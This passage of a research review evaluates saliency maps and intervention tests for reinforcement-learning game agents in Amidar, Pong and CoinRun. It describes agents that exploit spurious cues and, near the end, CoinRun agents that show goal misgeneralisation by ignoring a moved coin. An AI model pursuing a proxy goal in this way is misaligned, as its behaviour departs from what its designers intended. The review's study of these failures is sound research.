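In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, even though the score does not affect the maze or the enemies. Atrey and colleagues considered that the agent might associate a rising score with more reward, or might use the score to look up its next action, since Amidar always runs the same way. They tested the claim that the agent uses the score to guide its route across the board and therefore follows similar paths in each game.

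They altered the displayed score in four ways. In one version, it reset to 0 every 5 to 20 timesteps. In another, it changed at similar intervals to a random number between 1 and 200. In the third, it stayed at one value for the whole game. In the fourth, it started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 points at every timestep. They averaged reward and saliency over 50 samples for the first 1,000 timesteps.

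The agent's reward changed in all four versions, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its pattern in the original game. The researchers measured how far the reward and the saliency each differed from the original game over time, and correlated the two differences. For object masking, the correlations were 0.274 with resets, 0.142 with random scores, 0.041 with a fixed score and 0.119 with a falling one. They take this as evidence that saliency does not determine behaviour, because similar maps accompanied different rewards.

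The correlations are weak, and the largest accounts for only about 7.5% of the variance. The paper's text describes them as insignificant for all but one intervention, but in its table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant (p = 0.20), and the other three have p-values below 0.001. Gradient maps gave correlations of 0.26 to 0.29 for the three versions with published values, and perturbation saliency gave correlations between −0.10 and −0.02. The p-values are not very reliable, because they were calculated as if 1,000 consecutive timesteps were independent observations.

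The way the analysis handled early deaths makes the correlations even harder to interpret. If an agent died before timestep 1,000, the researchers held its reward at the last value and set its saliency to zero for the remaining timesteps. From then on, its reward fell further behind that of the original game, and its saliency was lower too. An early death could therefore produce a positive correlation whether or not saliency was related to the agent's decisions. This can't explain all the results, since the correlations for perturbation saliency are slightly negative, but the analysis should have used only the timesteps when the agent was alive.

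A more basic problem is that a faithful map needn't change when the agent's reward does. Suppose an agent scores UP as $2n$, where $n$ is the displayed number. The gradient is 2 whether $n$ is 5 or 150. Replacing the correct number with a random one could ruin the agent's play, but a gradient map would stay the same and still be right. Saliency measures how strongly the number influences the output, but the action also depends on the number's value. Atrey and colleagues are therefore right that the map doesn't determine the agent's behaviour, but this isn't evidence that the map is unfaithful.

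The experiment partly supports the saliency map. When the researchers changed only the score shown on the screen, the agent played differently, so the score does influence the agent, as expected from the map. Beylier and colleagues altered an area of low saliency in Breakout for comparison, but nobody did this in Amidar.

It is less clear whether the agent uses the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues single out two changes as degrading performance, resetting the score and randomizing it, both of which destroy the normal order of the numbers. If the agent chose its moves by looking up the exact score, a fixed score should have been at least as harmful, because the agent would always look up the same move. The agent may use the score only loosely, or sudden jumps in the digits may disrupt the network in some other way.

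### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues thought, from watching the maps, that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This suggests that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. To test this, they first recorded 1,000 frames of normal play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player, counted in horizontal plus vertical steps. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again. If they were right, distance and saliency should be negatively correlated.

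The table gives the correlations for object masking and perturbation saliency. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Enemy | Object masking, observed | Object masking, moved | Perturbation, observed | Perturbation, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
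| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

The researchers conclude that distance and saliency are not correlated in normal play, and that moving the enemies has almost no effect. This is nearly right for object masking, although enemy 4 has a weak but significant correlation in the expected direction and enemy 3 has a weaker one in the opposite direction. The correlation reported for enemy 2 probably has a misplaced decimal point, because its p-value of 0.35 is what a correlation of −0.0298 would give with 1,000 frames.

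The conclusion does not hold for perturbation saliency in normal play, where closer enemies did tend to look brighter. All five correlations are significant and have the expected sign. They are weak, since distance accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in an enemy's saliency. The p-values again do not account for the similarity of neighbouring frames.

This still wouldn't show that the agent responds to nearby enemies. The player is almost always salient, and when an enemy comes close, the blur around it may also cover part of the player and make the enemy look important. Object masking removes only the enemy, which could explain why it shows less of a pattern. But moving the enemies should produce the same artefact, and only enemy 1 shows a significant effect when moved. With five enemies tested, one p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence of an effect.

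The gradient maps add little evidence. In normal play, four of the five enemies have significant but very small negative correlations. For the moved enemies, the published table contains only zeros, including the p-values. A p-value of zero would mean an extremely significant effect, which is inconsistent with a correlation of zero. Probably either the measurement failed or the saliency never varied, and neither is good evidence that distance has no influence.

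Independent tests suggest that the agent may not need to watch the enemies. Tosch and colleagues observed that Amidar's enemies move in fixed loops, which their version of the game reproduces with a table of positions over time. They tested an agent trained with A2C, the same algorithm that Atrey and colleagues used, against enemies that followed other rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player on sight. The agent could still do fairly well by jumping, which lets the player get past enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops it had trained on. Tosch and colleagues conclude that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

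An agent that has memorised the enemies' timetable has little reason to respond more strongly to nearby enemies. A faithful saliency map of such an agent might therefore show little or no correlation between how close an enemy is and how salient it is. The agent could even be using the score as a clock to predict where the enemies will be, which would explain why the score is so salient, but nobody has tested this.

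### The verdict and its reception

Atrey and colleagues (ICLR 2020) concluded that saliency maps are best seen as "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". The survey and the three studies support this as advice about how to use the maps. Maps that highlighted a tunnel, score or enemy gave the researchers ideas about the agent, but they needed an experiment to test each one. The studies are much weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful, because nobody had independently established what these agents relied on and there was no control agent. A surprising map could therefore reflect either the method or the agent.

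David Jensen, a co-author, ran into the same ambiguity in another project. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how he and others tried to explain an Amidar agent by asking what it would have done in slightly different situations. They expected answers such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy", but the agent did not react consistently to the alternatives. After much debugging, they began to suspect the agent instead of their explanation method. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere, and the score plummeted in every case.

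Druce and colleagues conclude that the agent had memorised good choices for familiar states and that its actions were "fundamentally unexplainable". The second conclusion is too strong, because even a memorised choice depends on something in the image, and a faithful map could show which pixels trigger it. The map could not show a general rule such as "avoid nearby enemies" if the agent had never learned one. This agent used a different learning algorithm, DQN, so the finding doesn't prove that the A2C agent had memorised its moves, but it makes that explanation more plausible.

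More recent papers treat the conclusion of Atrey and colleagues as established. Saulières refers readers to them for a detailed analysis of saliency maps in reinforcement learning. Maier and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the interventions showed that popular explanations are often unfalsifiable and do "not hold up". Their claim overstates the evidence, because the interventions tested only three hypotheses on agents in two games, and the complaint about unfalsifiable claims came from the survey.

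Maier and colleagues use the verdict to argue that researchers need systems whose inner workings they know completely. Their rebuilt Atari console exactly matches an established emulator's memory and screen images on all 64 games they tested. This addresses one weakness of Toybox, whose games are only close copies. But knowing how the console works does not explain why a neural network presses a particular button, so it can't by itself show whether a saliency map of an agent is faithful.

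Beylier and colleagues cite the survey's figure of 7% as the share of claims that were "experimentally verified", although the survey counted claims with any additional experimental evidence. They accept the criticism and try to make saliency maps more useful for testing ideas. They add up saliency over whole objects, average it over 50 frames, and compare many agents instead of interpreting one picture. They also use the same frames throughout training, so any change in saliency must come from changes in the network rather than from bright colours or sharp edges in the images. They then check the resulting ideas against the agents' behaviour. In a modified Pong game, for example, agents most often played the ball that had more saliency.

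The Breakout test recoloured the bricks without moving them, so it is closer to a distortion than to a game-state intervention. It was still informative, because a distortion can be a good test of whether an agent depends on an object's appearance. Testing a claim about aiming or avoiding enemies, however, requires changing the game state.

Beylier and colleagues also made a larger change to a task in which a simulated human arm had to press one of four coloured buttons according to the colour on a display. The saliency suggested that the agents relied heavily on the felt position of the arm and little on seeing the buttons, which always stayed in the same place. When the researchers trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm, saliency on the buttons was significantly higher. The researchers suggest that the original agents had overfitted to the fixed positions.

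The agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average and the original agents scored 76.4, so some of the difference in saliency may come from comparing agents that had barely learned the task with agents that had mastered it. Moving the buttons for the original agents, without retraining them, would have been a more direct test. If they kept pressing where the buttons used to be, their behaviour would confirm what the saliency maps suggested.

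## Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the position of the opponent's paddle is a spurious cue that nobody planted. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the paddle's height is nearly always close to the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can learn to use the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their own.

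They discovered this with agents whose decisions people can read. A concept bottleneck model first turns its input into concepts that people understand, and then bases its output on those concepts alone. The researchers' version for reinforcement learning, the successive concept bottleneck agent or SCoBot, does this in stages:

$$s_t\rightarrow\Omega_t\rightarrow\Gamma_t\rightarrow a_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the game, and $\Omega_t$ lists the objects in it and their properties, such as position, size and colour. $\Gamma_t$ contains relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, and $a_t$ is the action. People choose which relations the agent can use. A small neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions based on these relations. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of simple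 comparisons.

For one Pong frame, they traced the agent's decision through the tree and found that it rested on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This suggested that the agent was at least partly ignoring the ball's position. Yet the SCoBots played well, averaging 17.2. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21.

The researchers then let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 0.996, so either one accounts for about 99% of the variance in the other. The correlation is probably somewhat lower when a strong agent plays, because a strong agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent isn't. But the ball is then flying away from the agent, so the agent's own position matters less. The researchers also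 note that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide than the ball itself.

### Hiding the opponent and stopping it

To test whether agents depended on the opponent, Delfosse and colleagues made it invisible while it kept playing. The agents were SCoBots and ordinary convolutional agents, which see only pixels, all trained on normal Pong with the PPO algorithm. The convolutional agents averaged 16.4 in normal Pong. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in normal Pong. The researchers report the same result for a DQN agent.

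A second test keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) includes this game-state intervention, called "lazy enemy", in a collection of Atari games modified by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, two memory cells hold the opponent's height, but the game overwrites one of them at every step, so only changing the other affects play.

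The convolutional PPO agents in this experiment scored 16.0 in normal Pong and −12.6 against the opponent that stops. They still did better than random play, which scored −20.1. In a game to 21, the agents would have lost about 21 to 8 and a random player about 21 to 1. PPO agents trained against this opponent from the start averaged 18.1, so the altered game is playable. It should be slightly easier than the original, because the opponent no longer follows the ball when it heads to the agent's side, so the opponent has to catch up afterwards.

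Agents that receive a list of numbers describing the objects on the screen, instead of pixels, can do even worse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), such agents won normal Pong 21 to 0 but lost 21 to 0 when the opponent stopped moving.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired their SCoBot by removing the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. The new agent averaged 17.5 in normal Pong and could also play with the opponent hidden. Hiding the opponent makes no difference to this agent, because it receives no information about the opponent in either game. Its score in normal Pong shows that information about the ball and the agent's own paddle is enough to play well. The researchers also removed some other inputs, including colours, so the two SCoBots differ in more than their access to the opponent.

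The researchers also tried penalizing the agent for being far from the ball's height, mainly because a beginner in Pong scores so rarely. An untrained agent normally needs about 2,200 steps to win a point, and the penalty reduced this to about 820. The researchers observed that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent, although they could still see it. They give no scores for this, but the observation suggests that the shortcut arises partly because the reward gives so little information about how to play.

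### What the saliency maps had shown

Delfosse and colleagues report that a convolutional Pong agent easily beat the visible opponent but could not return the ball when the opponent was hidden. Saliency maps of such agents highlighted the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent. These looked like the maps of a good player, who needs the ball's position to return it and the opponent's position to aim past it. They also looked more sensible than a 2018 map of a Pong agent, which highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. The maps in Delfosse and colleagues' appendix come from DQN agents in earlier work.

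Delfosse and colleagues say that the result casts doubt on the faithfulness of such maps and, more importantly, their granularity. The second criticism is much better supported. The maps did mark the opponent, which turned out to be the feature that mattered. To show that they were unfaithful, we would need evidence that something else they highlighted, most obviously the ball, had little influence on the agent.

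The researchers could have tested whether the agent relied on the ball by hiding it and leaving the opponent visible. If the agent had played as well as before, the saliency map's highlight on the ball would have been wrong or at least greatly exaggerated. But the ball may well have influenced the agent, since its horizontal position shows when it will arrive, even if the agent gets the ball's height from the opponent. The agents scored better than random against the opponent that stops, which could mean they made some use of the ball, but an agent that waited at the opponent's height would also return a few shots by luck.

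The map did not show what the agent used the opponent's paddle for. An agent could use it to decide where to aim or to estimate where the ball is, and either use could produce three bright patches. An observer who expects the first use will see nothing wrong. This makes the Pong shortcut harder to spot than the hint pixels of 2018, which had no legitimate role in the game.

Saliency maps might have helped more if researchers had added up the saliency on each object over many frames and compared the totals with those of a control agent. PPO agents trained against the opponent that stops would be good controls, since they can't rely on its height to find an incoming ball. The published pictures don't include such a comparison, and their captions don't name the saliency method, so the brightness of the patches is hard to interpret.

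### When either cue is enough

The maps of the Pong agents did at least highlight the opponent. A perturbation map can miss a cue like this altogether, because the opponent and the ball carry almost the same information. This happened with the toy agent that scores UP as the larger of $e$ and $b$, the heights of the opponent and the ball above its own paddle. At $e=b=1$, each object has a saliency of zero. But erasing both brings UP down from 1 to 0 and DOWN up from −1 to 0, and the agent no longer has any preference for moving up. The saliency of the pair is therefore

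$$\tfrac12\left(1^2+1^2\right)=1.$$

Covering one part of the image at a time can't reveal this. Covering every pair of positions takes a lot of computation, because the 256 positions in the original perturbation method make 32,640 pairs. Erasing whole objects takes much less, since the three moving objects in Pong make only three pairs.

Because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay, the saliencies depend on which way the ball is moving. When the ball is falling, the opponent is slightly above it, say at $e=1$ and $b=0.9$. Erasing the opponent now lowers UP to 0.9 and raises DOWN to −0.9, which gives the opponent a saliency of 0.01, while the ball's is still zero. When the ball is rising, the values of $e$ and $b$ swap, and so do the saliencies. A gradient map of the UP score would show 1 on the opponent and 0 on the ball when the ball is falling, and the reverse when it is rising.

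These maps correctly describe the effect of each change, but none of them shows how the agent would behave if the opponent and the ball were far apart. Suppose the opponent has stopped at $e=1$ and the ball is coming in at $b=-1$. UP scores 1, and the agent moves away from the ball. An experimenter would discover this by moving the opponent, but someone who saw no saliency on the opponent might conclude that it didn't matter.

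### Reliance on the opponent or an unfamiliar screen

As in the altered Amidar games, the agent may play poorly only because the screen is unlike those it trained on (a distribution shift). A convolutional Pong agent never sees a screen without an opponent during training, so making the opponent invisible could disrupt its network in ways unrelated to following the paddle. An agent that receives a list of objects has a similar problem. If the missing paddle's vertical position is set to 0, for instance, the agent receives the position of a paddle at the edge of the screen.

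Stopping the opponent is a better test because the screen still contains all the usual objects in their usual colours. Delfosse and colleagues say in *HackAtari* that changes of this kind cause no distribution shift in pixel values. This is true of the individual objects, but their arrangement is unusual, because an agent in normal training rarely sees the ball approaching while the opponent's paddle is at a very different height. Any test that separates the paddle's height from the ball's must create such scenes.

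The direction of the agent's mistakes would help show whether it relies on the opponent's paddle or is confused. An agent that follows the opponent should wait near the height where the opponent stopped, while a confused agent should miss the ball less predictably. Experimenters could record the height of the agent's paddle whenever the ball reached the agent's side, and check whether it was closer to the ball's height or the opponent's. The published tables give only scores, which aren't enough to tell these failures apart.

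This distinction matters because Atari agents also fail after changes that don't obviously break a shortcut. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) moved the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right, a change people often don't notice. A DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 475. In Breakout, they made the ball and paddle red, and a PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4. An agent that uses the right objects, the ball and the paddle, can still fail this test if it has learned to recognise them only by their usual appearance.

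There is nevertheless strong evidence that Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle. Before anyone altered the game, the decision tree already suggested that the SCoBot relied on the paddles, and the agents then failed two quite different tests of that idea. However, the tree is direct evidence only about the SCoBot. The claim that convolutional agents use the same shortcut is inferred from their failures, and recording where they moved would strengthen it.

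### Checking whether the altered task is still possible

An agent could also fail because the experimenter has made the task impossible. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) proposes a way to rule this out when testing for causal confusion, in which an agent relies on a correlation between features that doesn't hold in every situation. The method alters one feature at a time and compares the agent with others trained without certain features. If one of the others succeeds where the original agent fails, the task must still be possible.

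To limit the work, the method tests an agent only in critical states, which are local peaks of the state value. A state $s$ is critical if

$$V(s)\ge V(s')$$

for every state $s'$ that the agent can reach from it in one action. In practice, these are mostly moments just before a large reward. In each critical state, the method sets one feature to a new value, whatever the other features are, and lets the agent continue for a few steps.

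Gajcin and Dusparic keep only altered states that were rare in the agent's recorded play. A state's novelty is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the number of times the agent visited it, or 1 if it never did. They require a novelty above 0.9. Two visits already reduce novelty to about 0.71, so only states that the agent visited at most once remain.

A second network learns a separate policy for each of several subsets of the features. During training, the method picks a subset at random for each episode and hides the other features. It detects causal confusion in an altered environment $A$ if one of these policies earns far more reward over $k$ steps than the original policy $\pi$:

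$$R_k(A,\pi)\ll R_k(A,\pi_{G'}).$$

Here $G'$ is the subset of features that the more successful policy uses.

In one experiment, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination on a five-by-five grid. The researchers added a description of the passenger that normally indicated the destination. They trained an agent with the true destination scrambled, so it had to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states and flagged the four in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger, one for each possible destination. The method flagged none of the states where the taxi was about to pick someone up, which is correct because the destination doesn't matter then.

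In the other experiment, a car waited behind another vehicle at a traffic light. The researchers scrambled the light during training, so the agent learned to copy the vehicle in front. The method flagged the case where that vehicle drove through a red light and the agent followed. A policy that couldn't see what the other vehicle was doing stopped correctly. But this policy would be dangerous elsewhere, since a driver can't avoid a collision without knowing what the vehicle ahead is doing. Similarly, a Pong agent is right to use the opponent's position to aim a shot but not to find the ball.

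After retraining the agents to use the recommended features in the situations where they had failed, the researchers no longer found causal confusion. But in the traffic experiment, they also retrained the agent in a world where the other vehicle sometimes ran red lights, so its improvement may come partly from training on cases where the correlation failed.

The researchers knew what was wrong with each agent in these experiments, because they had forced it to rely on the cue. They also made the problem easier to detect than it would usually be. The taxi game had five features, which gives 32 possible subsets, but the researchers tested only four, including one that removed only the misleading feature. In the traffic game, which had six features, they tested three of the 64 subsets. The features were also named quantities, such as a destination or the colour of a light, which are much easier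 to alter separately than the pixels of an Atari screen. The researchers call the work exploratory and acknowledge that it needs to scale better.

The comparison doesn't fully solve the problem of distribution shift either. A policy that doesn't receive a feature as input is unaffected by unusual values of it, so its success shows only that the altered task is possible. The original policy may have failed because it used the feature as a shortcut or because the unfamiliar value disrupted it. The repaired SCoBot's ability to play against an invisible opponent likewise shows that Pong is still possible with the opponent hidden, but hiding the opponent didn't change that agent's inputs.

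### Simplified games and object masks

By 2025, HackAtari had grown from 50 variations of 16 games to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Blüml and colleagues argue that researchers should test agents on simplified games, because a low score in a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty. If people do at least as well after a change and an agent does much worse, the agent has probably learned something other than the intended skill.

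They tested agents from six learning algorithms against the Pong opponent that stops, with 30 games for each agent. Their measure of the change in performance first subtracts the score of a random player, $R$, from the agent's score, $M$:

$$\frac{(M_{\text{modified}}-R_{\text{modified}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

The table gives their scores, averaged over the middle half of the results. The last column shows the result of the formula using the random scores from the 2024 experiments, which were −20.7 for normal Pong and −20.1 for the modified game.

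| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent stops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −87% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −72% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −90% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −95% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −87% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −12% |

The shortcut is therefore not limited to one algorithm. IMPALA is the exception, and its two scores are close enough that the difference could be chance. It may follow the ball, but it also played normal Pong less well than most of the others. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its different network may explain why it generally copes better with modified games. In their appendix, however, they describe the PPO agents as using the same style of image encoder as IMPALA, while in the main text they describe them as using the standard one. If the appendix is right, the encoder alone can't explain the difference in Pong. The IMPALA and PPO agents would be a good pair for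 testing a saliency map, since a useful map should distinguish them.

Blüml and colleagues also asked people to play 15 of the games, with at least eight players per game. On average, people did better in the modified version than in the original in 13 games, including Pong, and worse in two. They always played the original first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People aren't necessarily better than the flawed agents. In the smaller 2024 study, human players averaged −13.7 in normal Pong and −12.2 against the opponent that stops, which is about what the PPO agents scored after their collapse.

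An agent's score can also collapse in a simplified game for reasons other than a spurious cue. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her, but punching monkeys earns more points than reaching the joey. When the experimenters removed the monkeys and other dangers, PPO agents fell from 13,525 points to zero, though they had learned what they were rewarded for. In the 2024 experiments, even PPO agents trained on the safe version scored zero. The Pong result is easier to interpret, because agents trained on the modified game did learn to play it.

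The results for Breakout match what Beylier and colleagues found when they recoloured the bricks. When all the bricks were red, Blüml and colleagues' PPO agent scored 413, up from 391 in the normal game, while their i-DQN agent's score fell from 259 to 103. This supports the idea that agents with the same task can depend on different parts of the screen.

Researchers have also tried to prevent shortcuts by giving agents simpler images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* tests several forms of masking, which removes the background and leaves the objects. All the agents below scored 21 in normal Pong. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

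| What the agent receives | Score when the opponent stops | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | −4.38 | −11 to 0 |
| Object masks | 20.00 | 20 to 20 |
| Binary masks | 11.25 | −2 to 20 |
| Class masks | 8.25 | 3 to 14 |
| Separate planes | 12.44 | −1 to 20 |
| List of object properties | −21.00 | −21 to −21 |

The performance of the agents with object masks hardly dropped, although their images still showed the opponent and its height was as good a cue as before. It isn't clear why. Most of a Pong screen is plain background, so the masks remove little that could distract an agent. The wide ranges for two of the other masks suggest that chance differences between training runs may decide whether an agent learns to depend on the opponent. The agents with a list of object properties received the cue in its most convenient form, a number, and lost every point.

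In other games, masking doesn't reliably protect agents when the rules or the behaviour of objects change, though it works better against changes in appearance. Among the object-based agents that Blüml and colleagues tested, SCoBots with decision trees held up best, losing less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 modified games. Such agents are still easier to diagnose than convolutional ones, because a reader can see in the tree that the agent compares the heights of the two paddles, whereas a heatmap can only highlight the paddles.

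## CoinRun agents that miss hazards or ignore the coin

Researchers can study a convolutional agent, which has no decision tree to read, by finding parts of its network that respond to particular objects and disabling them. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* with an agent that plays the game CoinRun. Other researchers later moved the game's coin, its only source of reward, and found that the same agent ran straight past it.

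*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. In this platform game, the player starts at the far left of a level and must get past lava, enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the far right. Touching a hazard ends the level without reward. A program generates each level from a random seed, so an agent can train on a practically unlimited number of levels and gains little by memorising a route.

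Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with the PPO algorithm for about 2 billion timesteps. The agent receives one 64 by 64 colour image at a time and has no memory, but two small squares in the corner of the image encode the player's speed. The network outputs a probability for each action and a value estimate. Because only the coin earns reward, the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will reach the coin, discounted slightly for each timestep it will take to get there.

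### How the researchers found the features

They worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where it was easiest to recognise what the network was detecting. The layer has 32 channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly some pattern is present at each position in the image.

First, the researchers calculated how much each activation contributed to the value estimate. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for the image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is $V(x)=F(A(x))$. Multiplying each activation by the gradient of $F$ would give a rough answer, but that gradient describes only small changes around the current activations. The researchers instead used integrated gradients, which average the gradient while all the activations grow from zero to their actual values:

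$$\text{attribution}(x)=A(x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions add up to $V(x)-F(0)$, where $F(0)$ is the value estimate when every activation in the layer is zero. For example, suppose the layer has one activation, $a=2$, and $F(a)$ is the smaller of $a$ and 1. The gradient at $a=2$ is zero, so the rough method assigns the activation zero attribution. But as $a$ rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is $2\times0.5=1$, which equals the amount the activation raised the output.

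Next, they grouped the channels into a few features. They calculated attributions for several thousand images and arranged them in a table $M$, with a row for every position in every image and a column for every channel. They then split $M$ approximately into two smaller tables,

$$M\approx WH,$$

in which no number is negative. Each row of $H$ is a feature, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and $W$ records how much of each feature is present at each position. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, can't handle negative numbers, so the researchers put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows. Most of the resulting features consisted almost entirely of one channel.

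The researchers looked at the patches of game images that activated each feature most and gave it a label such as "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin" or "enemy moving left". They could then draw saliency maps with a different colour for each kind of object, using one map for features that raise the value estimate and another for features that lower it. The labels simplify what the features respond to; for example, one coin feature also responded strongly to the speed display when the player was running right at full speed.

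### Explaining the agent's mistakes

The agent failed about 1 in 200 levels, and Hilton and colleagues used the maps to examine some of these failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, jumped too far and hit it. In another, the agent pressed down to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was about to land on moved out of view. The explanations are plausible, but the researchers chose the examples by hand and did not replay the failures with changes such as keeping the buzzsaw visible throughout.

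They also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had implied. At one such moment, the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for a single timestep. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% when the buzzsaw feature responded to the crouching player. A map of whole-image influence would have highlighted both places, but the named features also suggested that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin and the player for a buzzsaw.

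### Making the agent blind to a hazard

Hilton and colleagues then tested two of the features by removing them from the network. If $v$ is the list of channel weights that defines a feature, the matrix

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any set of activations that points in the direction of $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers multiplied the weights of the next layer by $P$, so that this layer could no longer receive the feature. Since the features were nearly single channels, this was close to disconnecting one channel.

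They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed. They also tested the original agent in a game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed for each reason.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
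| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map that merely looks sensible, because the prediction could have failed. The agent could have kept dodging buzzsaws without the feature, or started failing at everything. Instead, deaths by buzzsaw rose 34-fold and other deaths did not. Each edited agent is also a control for the other, since removing the enemy feature left buzzsaw deaths unchanged.

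The researchers had found these features through the value estimate, but the agent chooses its moves with the policy, a separate output of the same network. The collisions in the test show that the policy depends on these features too.

However, the edit did not make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws. Removing the feature had about 39% of the effect of making them invisible. When Hilton and colleagues repeated the procedure, they reached around 50% before other abilities suffered, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in ways that the maps did not show. The enemy edit was a little less precise than the buzzsaw edit, because deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. This may be because enemies can turn round, but the feature may also respond to some enemies moving right.

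The edits validate two features, but not the maps of individual images. A map also gives each feature a size and a sign, which could be wrong even if the feature is real. In one published example, the buzzsaw feature raised the value estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. The researchers did not remove the coin feature, so they did not test whether the agent needed to see the coin.

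### Moving the coin

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

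The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so the coin's new position hadn't simply confused them. This makes the result easier to interpret than the sharp drop in Pong agents' performance when their opponent disappears, which might be partly due to the unfamiliar screen.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the standard agent may have done better because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed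 the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, even when they had only ever seen the coin at the end of a level.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the basic result in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level in training was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere.

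Langosco and colleagues also define the failure mathematically. They compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it is following some fixed rule $d$ without any goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability given to each reward function or rule in advance. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The formula was tested on paths generated in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.067 for paths that imitated an agent with one memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.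 It also uses only the agent's behaviour, so it can't detect a wrong goal until the agent meets a situation where the right goal would lead to different behaviour.

### What attribution showed in these agents

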